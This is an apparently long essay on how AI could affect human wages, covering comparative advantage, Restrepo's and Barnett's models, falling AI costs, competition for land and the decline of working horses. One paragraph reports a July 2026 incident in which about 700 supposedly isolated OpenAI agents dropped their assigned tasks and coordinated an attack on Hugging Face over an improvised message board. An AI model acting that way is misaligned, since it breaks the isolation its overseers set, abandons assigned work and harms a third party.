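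In the model, a firm that uses AI pays a person the price of an AI copy, plus the value of whatever the person does better, minus the value of whatever they do worse. The person therefore earns more than the AI only if their advantages are worth more to the firm than their disadvantages cost it. Imas and colleagues give a second example with ten skilled workers who coordinate as poorly as the AI, and one coordinator who is far better at coordinating but has only a sixth of their task skills. As the AI's skills pass those of the ten workers, the workers leave the firms that use AI. The coordinator moves from a human team to an AI team and still earns more than an AI copy costs. The coordinator's pay also falls as the AI improves, but the coordinator loses less than others.

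The coordinator's position also depends on AI remaining bad at coordination. In the main example, once AI coordinates well enough that larger firms always produce more per member, one giant AI firm takes over the largest market and some coordinators lose their jobs. If the AI is also better than everyone at the tasks, all the coordinators lose their jobs. The specialists find work in a smaller market, which the authors attribute to comparative advantage, citing the economist Pascual Restrepo. They add that this describes AI only around the threshold of superintelligence and that they haven't examined what happens as it improves further.

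Today's AI systems seem to coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that implies doubling the number of agents working together raises output by only 39% to 60%, although this ignores the value of finishing sooner. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, joined in instead of carrying out their assigned tasks. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination, which it was for the firm running the agents. But the 700 agents organised a joint attack over an improvised message board, which also suggests that the ability to coordinate may not be far off.

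### Work that needs a person, and buyers who want one

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, argues that whether AI can do a job without any human involvement matters more than how clever the AI is. If every piece of work needs some human judgement, accountability or physical action, human time remains the bottleneck even when compute is unlimited and free, and all the income goes to workers. But expertise becomes less valuable, because everyone has the same capable AI to help them. If AI can work alone and there is more compute than problems to use it on, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job.

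Garicano uses radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI models outperformed radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet demand for radiologists and their wages were at all-time highs when Garicano wrote. He thinks this is because liability and the variety of real cases keep a person involved in each one. Better AI or a change in the law could remove both protections.

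A preference for human work would be harder for AI to erode. If buyers want a service because a person provides it, a machine can't supply the same thing however good it becomes. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep human, and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. But they also warn that human judges may become hard to justify if AI judges are demonstrably fairer, and that people may eventually be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one. In their simulation, an economy that restricts automation to raise wages eventually loses almost all of the output it could have had.

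How much people would earn from such a preference depends on the share of income that buyers spend on it. Suppose workers get 60% of all income today, and AI then makes the economy ten times as large while taking over everything except services that buyers want from a person. Total pay rises by two thirds if buyers spend 10% of their income on those services, but falls by a sixth if they spend 5%. In a much richer economy, a fairly small share is enough to keep total pay from falling, but buyers must still prefer a person when cheaper and better alternatives arrive.

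*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 1,025 participants and real money. People designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent over three rounds, and played each version before asking for changes. An AI also designed games on its own by sending the same agent a single message, with no chance to try out the result. Other participants then stated how much they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of a basic version.

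In the main study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. The AI's games also beat those of 180 professionals from creative industries, but by a smaller margin. Before they saw the AI's ideas, amateurs expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more.

Telling buyers whether a person or an AI had designed a game made no detectable difference to the price gap between the two. Across the studies, the AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than people's games when buyers weren't told and 6.0 cents more when they were. Buyers who weren't told could hardly have worked it out for themselves, since they guessed that the AI's games and people's games were about equally likely to be human. Some buyers also knew that a human designer would receive whatever they paid, but that didn't lead them to pay more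 for the human games either.

This is good evidence against the idea that buyers will pay more for anything a person helped make. It is much weaker evidence about nurses, priests or live musicians, because the buyers never met the designers, an AI wrote the code for every game, and each purchase bought about a minute of entertainment. Conlon and Schwardmann cite earlier research in which people valued products more when they could see the human effort behind them. *Human or Robot?* (2025), a study of delivery services, cites a finding that customers in luxury settings want human staff because they associate them with prestige. However, demand for prestige may not support many jobs.

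### Whether people still improve on AI alone

In the models above, people keep their jobs if adding them to AI raises output by more than they cost. Many experiments have compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. The best known summary is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues, which covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that working together hurt performance in decision-making and improved it in creating content, and that the later studies, from 2022 and 2023, showed no overall effect.

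Whether combining people and AI helped depended on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives a case in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The team did worse than the AI alone because the people weren't good at judging when to trust it.

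Most of the AI in those experiments predates today's systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI teams still beat people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and still did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 (0.23 in the earlier analysis). Only 171 of the comparisons include the AI working alone, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers, so the exact figures could shift.

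These results count against the hope that people will stay employed by checking the work of AI that is better than they are. They are less relevant to comparative advantage, which is a reason for people and AI to do different things. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, although this is a correlation and may reflect other features of those experiments. The experiments also don't test Noah Smith's argument about scarce compute, because an experiment that measures the AI alone always has enough AI to do the whole task.

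### Employment so far

The clearest sign of substitution is among young workers. Besides the 19% gap that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found, Imas and colleagues cite studies that estimate the fall in junior employment in exposed occupations at as little as 7.7%. The fall has come through reduced hiring, and starting wages have dropped by 4.2%. Senior workers' pay and employment have held steady or risen. On online freelance platforms, jobs and earnings both fell after generative AI arrived, and the remaining jobs shifted towards more complex work.

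However, a 2026 study by Yotzov and colleagues, cited in the same survey of the evidence, found that adopting chatbots changed total earnings and hours only minimally. Humlum and Vestergaard found that only 3% to 7% of the time workers saved with AI translated into higher pay. This evidence mostly predates AI agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves. It is also compatible with the losses among young workers, who are too small a part of the workforce to change the totals much.

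One study of customer support found that AI helped the least experienced workers most, yet entry-level jobs in occupations exposed to AI have declined. Garicano's explanation is that a tool that lets a novice work like a veteran makes each novice more productive, but if AI can also handle the simpler cases on its own, employers need fewer novices.

Imas and colleagues attribute the difference between junior and senior workers to coordination, since entry-level work is closest to what AI can already do and experienced people still have an advantage in running teams. Other explanations also fit the pattern, such as employers cutting back on hiring before they lay anyone off. In their model, steady employment totals are also not very reassuring. In one version, all twelve specialists keep their jobs as AI gets better at coordination, until AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones and all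 twelve lose their jobs at once.

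## What copying does to the price of human work

When England bought wine from Portugal, it couldn't increase the number of Portuguese workers. Copying an AI worker takes minutes, so the supply grows as fast as firms can build chips and data centres to run the copies. Firms will keep building them as long as a machine rents for more than it costs.

Suppose a machine like the one in the first example costs about $1.75 million to build, lasts five years and needs $10 of electricity and upkeep an hour. Spread over the 43,800 hours in five years, the building cost is about $40 an hour, which brings the full cost to $50 an hour (leaving out interest). If machines rent for $80 an hour, companies will build more of them for the profit until the rent falls close to $50. If engineers later learn to build the same machine for $35,000 and run it for 20 cents an hour, competition will bring the rent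 down to about $1.

### The most anyone will pay for a person's hour

The machine cooks 20 meals an hour and a person cooks 2, so an hour of the person's work saves a tenth of a machine-hour. No buyer will pay more than a tenth of the machine's rent for it, because six minutes of machine time produces the same 2 meals. In general,

highest wage = machine's rent × (person's hourly output ÷ machine's hourly output)

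| Machine's rent per hour | Highest wage for a cook | Price of a meal | Price of a design | What the wage buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | $5 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 2 meals or 10 designs |
| $1 | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.01 | 2 meals or 10 designs |

If meals take only work to make, a meal now costs 5 cents, so the cook can still buy 2 of them with an hour's pay of 10 cents. Designs have become cheaper in the same proportion. The cook loses nothing as long as machines can make everything the cook buys and machine time is the only thing to pay for. But a wage of 10 cents buys little of anything whose price depends on land or fuel.

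Faster machines have a similar effect. If the machine becomes ten times faster at both tasks and still rents for $50, an hour of the cook's work saves only a hundredth of a machine-hour, so it sells for at most 50 cents. Meals and designs also cost a tenth as much, so the wage still buys 2 meals or 10 designs. As in Samuelson's examples, the cook loses when AI costs fall faster for cooking than for the things the cook wants to buy.

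The formula gives the maximum pay, so the cost of supervising people can push pay below it. The formula doesn't apply where buyers specifically want a human cook.

### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what this ceiling does to a whole economy. (He also sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.) In his model, the economy needs many kinds of work, and either people or computers can supply each kind:

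X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of one kind of work that gets done, L is the amount people do, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of a person's work. If computers can't do the work, α is infinite. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. In the example above, α is a tenth of a machine-hour for an hour of cooking and a hundredth for an hour of designing.

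Under this definition, some work that can be automated may not be worth the compute it takes. Restrepo covers physical work by treating Q as a bundle of compute and the energy robots use. He also assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. His example is an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly.

In their published comments on the chapter, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this is true of everything. For example, people watch sport partly because human athletes struggle and achieve something, and compute can't easily supply that. They add that the growth results would mostly still hold, because output can grow without limit even if AI does only some kinds of work.

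Restrepo also assumes that total compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. He divides work into two categories according to whether growth depends on it. Work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work increases or its price rises without limit. He suggests food and energy production, science, logistics and national security as examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it and without its price soaring. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and possibly academic economics.

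### Why machines take over the essential work

Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on all of the bottleneck work, although Ricardo's principle might seem to imply that they should specialise in some of it and leave the rest to people.

Suppose that ten people share an economy with 999 machines, and that its output is the square root of meals times designs, so both goods are essential. If the people do all the cooking and the machines do all the designing, the economy produces 20 meals and 99,900 designs an hour, for an output of about 1,410. Half of that goes to the cooks, who earn 71 each. But meals are so scarce that moving a single machine from designing to cooking doubles their number and raises output by about 40%. The machines' owners keep moving machines until 499 are cooking and 500 are designing. Output is then 22,361, and each human cook earns 2.24.

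This is consistent with Ricardo's principle, which doesn't require both sides to specialise. The cooks still only cook, while the machines make both goods and set their relative price, as they did in the first section when a thousand machines traded with ten people. That price was the best those people could get from trade, but it is far below what the cooks earned when no machine could cook.

People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only if it pays too little to justify the compute needed to automate it. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument as a prediction that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace, though Restrepo calls this an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work. In his model, anyone whose pay for such work rose to the cost of replacing them would face competition from machines, so people could keep familiar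 jobs but never get a raise.

### What people earn once machines can do everything

If all work is a bottleneck, output eventually follows a simple formula:

Y = A(Q + C)

Q is now the economy's total compute, A is the output that one more unit of compute adds, and C is the compute it would take to replicate everyone's work. A worker's wage is A times the compute they save, so people choose whichever of their possible tasks would take the most compute to replicate, and C is the total for those tasks. In the example, a machine adds 22.4 to output and a cook saves a tenth of a machine, so the cook earns 2.24.

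The table follows the ten people from an economy without machines to one with 999:

| | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No machines | 7.1 | 0.71 | 100% |
| 99 machines that can only design | 445 | 22.2 | 50% |
| 99 machines that can design and cook | 2,236 | 2.24 | 1% |
| 999 machines that can design and cook | 22,361 | 2.24 | 0.1% |

When the 99 machines learn to cook, output grows fivefold and the wage falls by 90%. Adding another 900 machines makes output ten times as large but does not change the wage. Compute keeps growing while C stays the same, so labour's share of income tends to zero and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the compute.

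To show how small labour's share could become, Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21 and might reach 10^54 in the long run. Eight billion brains at the upper estimate would perform 8 × 10^27, which is less than one part in 10^26 of that long-run total. The 10^54 figure is highly speculative, but labour's share would be below 1% even if computing stopped growing at 10^30.

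By this measure the end state is still distant, because human brains together have at least 80,000 times the computing power of the world's computers, which Restrepo puts at 10^21 operations a second. But that figure for computers dates from 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip designer Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so those shipments alone came to about twice Restrepo's world total.

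The brain is also a doubtful guide to how much compute a job takes. In October 2026 Jason Li and Lynette Bye wrote for Epoch AI that the computing capacity now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Even if the world's computing capacity were a hundred times Restrepo's figure, each agent would have less than a tenth of the compute in the lower estimate for a brain. If agents like these could do people's jobs, C would be much smaller than brain-based estimates, and so would labour's share.

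### Why average wages still end up higher

The cooks in the table end up earning three times what they earned before there were machines. Restrepo proves more generally that total wages in the AGI economy are never lower than they were before computers could do any of the work.

He asks what would happen if a small but representative group of workers, say a tenth of the workforce, left to set up a zone without AGI. With constant returns to scale, a tenth of the inputs yields a tenth of the output, so they would produce a tenth of what the whole economy made before AGI and earn their old wages. The AGI economy would lose the output they were adding, which in a competitive market equals their wages there. If the zone produced more than the AGI economy lost, the move would raise total output. A competitive economy has no such gains left to make, so the workers must already have been earning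 at least their old wages.

The result applies to total wages, so individual workers can still lose. Suppose five of the ten people can only cook and the other five can only design. Without machines, each earns 0.71. With plenty of machines that can do both, a cook earns 2.24 and a designer 0.22. Total wages rise by 74%, but the designers lose more than two thirds of their income.

Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which computers do no work, but people today already work alongside machines that make them more productive. They are closer to the second row of the table than the first, and moving from the second row to the third cuts their wages by 90% without contradicting the theorem. Thompson and colleagues make this objection and consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo suggests. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model also start out with machines, which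 is how their wages can end at about a third of their initial level.

The zone argument also depends on constant returns to scale, which may not hold for a small group. A tenth of the population might be unable to support its own drug research or chip factories, and would then earn less in the zone than people did before AGI.

The zone's members also need land, energy and minerals, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if they have to compete with the AGI economy for these. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. That is true in his model, but a rise in the total doesn't help a tenant who owns no land.

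Finally, the argument assumes that people receive what they add to output and can keep it. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change how the economy distributes income. If the owners could also seize the zone's land, leaving would no longer guarantee people their old wage.

Workers do better in an extension of the model where AI also does scientific research. Technology then improves as compute grows, and multiplies the output of both people and machines. Restrepo focuses on the effect on growth, but his formula implies that wages rise at the same rate as technology. If compute grew by 30% a year and technology grew a third as fast, wages would grow by about 10% a year and output by about 40%. Labour's share would still tend to zero, but wages would rise rapidly instead of staying flat as they do in the table.

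### Gradual and sudden falls

Wages can reach the ceiling in two ways. If compute is the main constraint, firms automate a task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. Restrepo finds that total wages then rise throughout. Pay for a skill falls for a while as machines take over one of its tasks, but workers gradually move to its other tasks.

If knowing how to automate the work is the main constraint, the compute is already available when the breakthrough comes, so machines take over the task at once. Once machines can do every task a group of workers can do, the group's pay drops suddenly to the ceiling. This happens to the cooks between the second and third rows of the table.

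Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit AI on some tasks and ability to limit it on others. The evidence from late 2026 fits this. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and when Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work in November, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Annual growth in the performance a dollar buys in ordinary processors slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. If growth in compute stalls, the end state may never arrive, but better algorithms can partly compensate. Thompson and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware.

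### How fast AI work is getting cheaper

A wage can't exceed the cost of having AI do the same work. Chip rents have been rising recently. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but even this growth hasn't caught up with demand. So for now, AI work is getting cheaper mainly because each job needs less machine time.

The largest price declines are for tokens. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the price of a million tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's much more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

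But cheaper tokens don't always make a task cheaper. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that such models may use orders of magnitude more tokens on the same test. If the price of a token falls to a tenth and a job takes twenty times as many tokens, the job costs twice as much.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by calculating the cost of running a model through a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute roughly a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Yet the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because companies were using larger models and more reasoning to reach scores that no earlier model could.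 OpenAI, for instance, spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

For this reason, AI often starts out as an expensive competitor. If only the newest models can do a worker's job, the ceiling on that worker's pay may be high at first and then fall quickly as cheaper models become able to do the same work.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. He estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and other ways of handling the data give rates from 29% to 59%. All of the decline came in 2025, mostly in the few months when notable new models appeared. For the price per completed task, Zhu concludes that the data don't establish any quality-adjusted decline.

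Emberson and Roodman, whose work Zhu discusses, offer a rival estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's result doesn't refute this, because he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, taken in the summer of 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's analysis, and he says he can't use it to test the decline they report.

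The per-token estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Zhu measures how list prices across the market relate to capability, while most of the others track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. An employer choosing between a person and an AI wants the cheapest AI that can do the job, so the second approach comes closer to measuring the price that caps wages. But a cheap model can match an older model's test score without doing the work as well. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs consistent with test questions having leaked into training data.

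The choice of estimate makes a large difference to how much time workers have. In the earlier example, the cook's highest wage fell from $5 to 10 cents, a 50-fold drop:

| Rate at which AI work gets cheaper | Time for a 50-fold fall |
| --- | --- |
| 40% a year (Zhu, per token) | Nearly 8 years |
| 5-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | 2 years 5 months |
| 10-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues, high end) | 1 year 8 months |
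| 13-fold a year (Emberson and Roodman, per task) | 1 year 6 months |

These times assume that the rate continues and that AI can already do the job well enough. AI can't yet do many jobs well enough, and in others it costs more than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of computer vision, which estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that cost is less of a barrier for recent language models. The longer tasks these models complete are no more expensive, relative to human labour, than the shorter ones, although this may be because the long tasks they succeed at tend to be cheap ones.

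Costs are also falling unevenly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest band of scores on a test of difficult science questions fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. If paid work follows the same pattern, the most that people can charge for expert answers will fall much faster than the prices of many things they buy.

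## Competition for land and energy, and wages below subsistence

The cook who earns 10 cents an hour can still eat if producing a meal requires only labour, because each meal takes 5 cents' worth. But producing food also requires land, and data centres and the power plants that supply them need land too.

Suppose the plot that grows one meal could instead house machines for 95 machine-hours. Each machine-hour costs $1 to provide, excluding land, and buyers will pay $1.01 for it. The machines' owners can then pay up to one cent per machine-hour for land, or 95 cents for the plot. A farmer has to match that offer, so a meal now costs $1. The cook's pay hardly changes, because it depends on the full cost of machine time, which has risen by only 1%.

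| Cost of the land behind a meal | Price of a meal | Meals an hour's pay buys | Hours of work for three meals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0.05 | 2 | 1.5 |
| $0.05 | $0.10 | 1 | 3 |
| $0.20 | $0.25 | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | 0.1 | 30 |

In the bottom row, a cook who needs three meals a day would have to work 30 hours a day to buy them. This is consistent with comparative advantage, because the cook still gives up fewer designs per meal than a machine does, finds work, and can buy about 10 designs with an hour's pay. Refusing to trade would be even worse, because someone without land can't grow anything.

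The machines win the bidding for land because they need so little of it for the work they do. Ten hours of cooking saves one hour of machine time, which uses one cent's worth of land, while the cook's three meals use $2.85 worth.

### How a richer village can starve

Rising land prices benefit people who own land. In a hypothetical village, 1,000 people each work eight hours a day at 10 cents an hour and eat three meals a day. The village's land could grow 10,000 meals a day, far more than the 3,000 they eat, so land costs almost nothing before the data centres arrive. Together the villagers earn $800 a day, spend $150 on food and have $650 left.

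Once AI companies are willing to pay 95 cents for each plot, the land brings in $9,500 a day, including what villagers pay for the plots that grow their own food. Wages bring the village's income to $10,300. Food now costs $3,000, which leaves $7,300 for other things, more than eleven times as much as before. If everyone owned an equal share of the land, each person would have $10.30 a day and need $3 of it for food.

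Suppose instead that 100 heads of families own all the land and the other 900 villagers own none. Each owner has $95.80 a day, and each of the others has 80 cents. The village as a whole has gained a great deal from trading with the AI companies, but nine tenths of its people can't afford even one meal a day. A tax of about 21% on land rents would raise the extra $1,980 a day that the 900 need, but the theory of trade doesn't require such a tax.

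Restrepo's result about higher average wages doesn't cover this case, though total income from wages and land does rise in the village, as he expected.

### Barnett's model

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. He uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land, which stands for anything essential that investment can't produce more of. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. AI that can do every job counts as additional labour, so copying it has the same effect as a huge increase in the workforce.

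The wage is the marginal product of labour:

wage = a A L^(a−1) K^b W^c

If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by n^(a−1) × n^b, which equals n^(−c) because a + b + c = 1. The wage falls because each worker has less land to work with. If land weren't in the formula, c would be zero and the wage wouldn't change.

| c | Change in wages after thousandfold growth in labour and capital | Improvement in technology needed to prevent the fall |
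| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | −29% | 1.4-fold |
| 0.1 | −50% | 2-fold |
| 0.3 | −87% | 8-fold |

In a competitive market, c is also the share of all income that goes to landowners. Natural resources earn a fairly small share of income today, which suggests that the effect is weak for now. But Barnett's formula keeps that share constant however large the economy becomes, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between land and everything else. If land starts with 5% of income and the elasticity is only 0.5, thousandfold growth raises land's share to 98% and cuts wages by more than 99.9%. If the elasticity is 2, wages fall by only 5%. Land's present share is therefore a poor guide to the long run, which depends much more on how far ingenuity can make up for a shortage of land, for example by growing food indoors or putting data centres where nobody farms.

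### Barnett's short run and long run

Wages could also fall before land becomes scarce, if AI workers multiply faster than the capital they work with. Barnett notes that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous project. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, a hundredfold increase in labour with no new capital would cut wages by 84%. Wages would recover as capital caught up.

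Yet he is fairly optimistic about the short run. AI can help build infrastructure and do research, so capital and technology should grow along with labour. He also sees the Industrial Revolution as an encouraging precedent. For thousands of years before it, population growth outran improvements in farming and kept most people close to subsistence. Afterwards, innovation outpaced population growth and wages rose. He considers it plausible that AI will likewise raise wages for many years, even after AGI is in wide use.

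His long-run pessimism comes from physical limits to technology. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation must therefore slow at some point, and if the number of AI workers keeps growing after that, each additional worker makes land scarcer and pushes wages down.

When all workers are human, starvation eventually stops wages from falling, because a smaller workforce raises them again. AI removes this floor, since AI workers remain worth running until their output no longer covers their own upkeep, which Barnett expects to be lower than a person's for the same work. A commenter on Tabarrok's post about horses illustrated this with energy use. A human body uses about 100 watts. If someone could build a worker that ran on 10 watts and was twice as fast as a person, the energy that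 keeps one person alive would run ten such workers, which would do the work of twenty people. An employer who had to cover the person's upkeep would then not choose the person.

Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are personal judgements, not results of the formula. His argument about physical limits shows that growth in technology must end within the next 30,000 years, which is weak support for a forecast about this century. Wages this century depend on whether technology improves fast enough. If labour and capital grew a thousandfold over 50 years, or about 15% a year, technology would have to improve by 1.4% a year to keep wages steady at c = 0.1, or by 4.2% a year at c = 0.3. A rate of 1.4% is ordinary by historical standards, while 4.2% would be exceptional, although AI researchers might achieve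 it.

He also says that he is forecasting wages, not welfare. People could live comfortably on investments, government payments or charity, and he is broadly optimistic that they will, though he doesn't rule out people losing their property to expropriation or revolution.

### Objections to the model

An economy can produce more than ever while most people are too poor to buy anything. Some critics find this incoherent, arguing that companies need customers. In the village, the customers are the landowners, who spend their rent, and the AI companies' owners, who spend their profits. The 900 landless villagers can't set up an economy of their own and feed each other, because that takes land too.

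A better objection is that governments would step in, and that feeding everyone would cost a trivial share of such an economy's income. This is quite likely right, and Barnett agrees. But people would then depend on transfers, whereas today most can support themselves because employers need them.

Others ask why AI should count as labour at all. It consists of chips and software that people invest in, like any other machinery, and for two centuries more machinery has meant higher wages. The label matters less than it seems to. What happens to wages depends on how easily AI can replace people and on what happens to output when both multiply while land doesn't. Suppose the amount of human work stays the same and machine work rises from nothing to 100 times as much:

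| | People and machines are interchangeable | Elasticity of substitution of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land isn't scarce, so doubling both doubles output | Wages don't change | Wages rise 11-fold |
| Land is so scarce that doubling both raises output by only 41% | Wages fall by 90% | Wages don't change |

Average wages don't fall just because a robot can do a person's work for a few cents of electricity, as the top left cell shows. People often say that nobody would hire them in that case, but if the robot turns a few cents' worth of electricity into valuable goods, the price of electricity will rise, and a person who makes the same goods can still sell them for something else of value. Wages fall only if adding robots leaves each worker with less to work with, as happens when land is scarce.

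Tabarrok disputes Barnett's other assumption, that people and AI are interchangeable, arguing that AI's lead over people varies from task to task. He notes that even more educated and less educated workers aren't interchangeable, and that economists estimate the elasticity of substitution between them at just under 2.

One formula covers both positions. If the number of machines grows and human work doesn't, wages fall only if land's share of income is greater than 1 divided by the elasticity of substitution between people and machines. Land would have to take more than half of all income at an elasticity of 2, but only more than a tenth at an elasticity of 10. Tabarrok's objection is therefore strong if his figure applies to AI, but the figure comes from workers with and without a degree, who are a doubtful guide to a machine that can do everything either group does. His objection also concerns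 what a wage buys in general. Because food takes more land than most things, a wage can buy fewer meals each year even as it buys more designs.

AI can compete with people for investment as well as land. Most people's productivity depends on tools, vehicles and buildings, and investors can instead put their money into machines that need no workers. In a comment beneath the LessWrong essay *Learning more from horse employment history*, its author models this choice roughly, using the traditional assumption that a third of the income in firms that employ people goes to equipment. If the fully automatic machines then become twice as productive and nothing else changes, investors shift money to them until people have 65% less equipment, and wages fall by 29%. To keep wages steady, technology that helps people work must improve at least a third as fast as technology that works without them. If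 the first improves by 1.5% a year and the second by 10%, wages halve in about 25 years, even with unlimited land.

### What happened to the horses

Horses are the usual example of workers replaced by machines. According to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), a history of the American tractor, the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 fewer than 3 million draft animals remained. In England, the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Clark says that all of these horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that this wage didn't cover their feed.

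Comparative advantage did not protect horses, as *Learning more from horse employment history* shows with an example. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul a ton 5 miles, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul a ton 50 miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who already has both, and has three acres to plough, gains 10 ton-miles of haulage a day by having the horse plough one of the acres. But if 10 ton-miles sell for less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

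The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it, so food wasn't what made horses too expensive to keep. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith says that horses lost out on urban land for stables and the time people spent looking after them. The figures fit this reasonably well. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 tractors saved American farmers 760 million hours a year of animal care, compared with 940 million hours of field work. The number of horses outside farms, many of them in towns, fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, when the decline on farms was only beginning. But urban land prices may not be the main reason the decline came later on farms, because a tractor that could work among growing crops didn't appear until 1924.

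The horse's story is in one respect the reverse of what Barnett fears, because horses needed far more land than the machines that replaced them. A British farmer calculated that a horse ate the produce of five acres, enough to feed six to eight people (Access, 2007). Feeding American horses and mules took about 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960, according to Olmstead and Rhode. Tractors ran on fuel that wasn't grown on cropland, so they freed land for human food. AI would put people in the horse's position, as the workers who need a lot of land for what they produce. But a growing population of machines would compete for that land, so food could become more expensive, whereas hay became cheaper when tractors replaced horses.

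Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in 1830 to 1 in 1833. Yet the number of horses employed in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because rail freight had to be hauled to and from the stations. Tractors also took decades to displace horses. They supplied 11% of the draught power on American farms in 1920, about 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960. The tractor's uneven lead delayed the horse's decline but did not prevent it, which is a reason to doubt Tabarrok's expectation that AI's uneven lead will spare people the same fate.

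By 1956, most of the remaining horses were hardly working. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports a survey for the US Department of Agriculture in which about a third of farms had used a horse or mule for at least one day's work that year. Two thirds of those had used them for less than ten days.

### How people differ from horses

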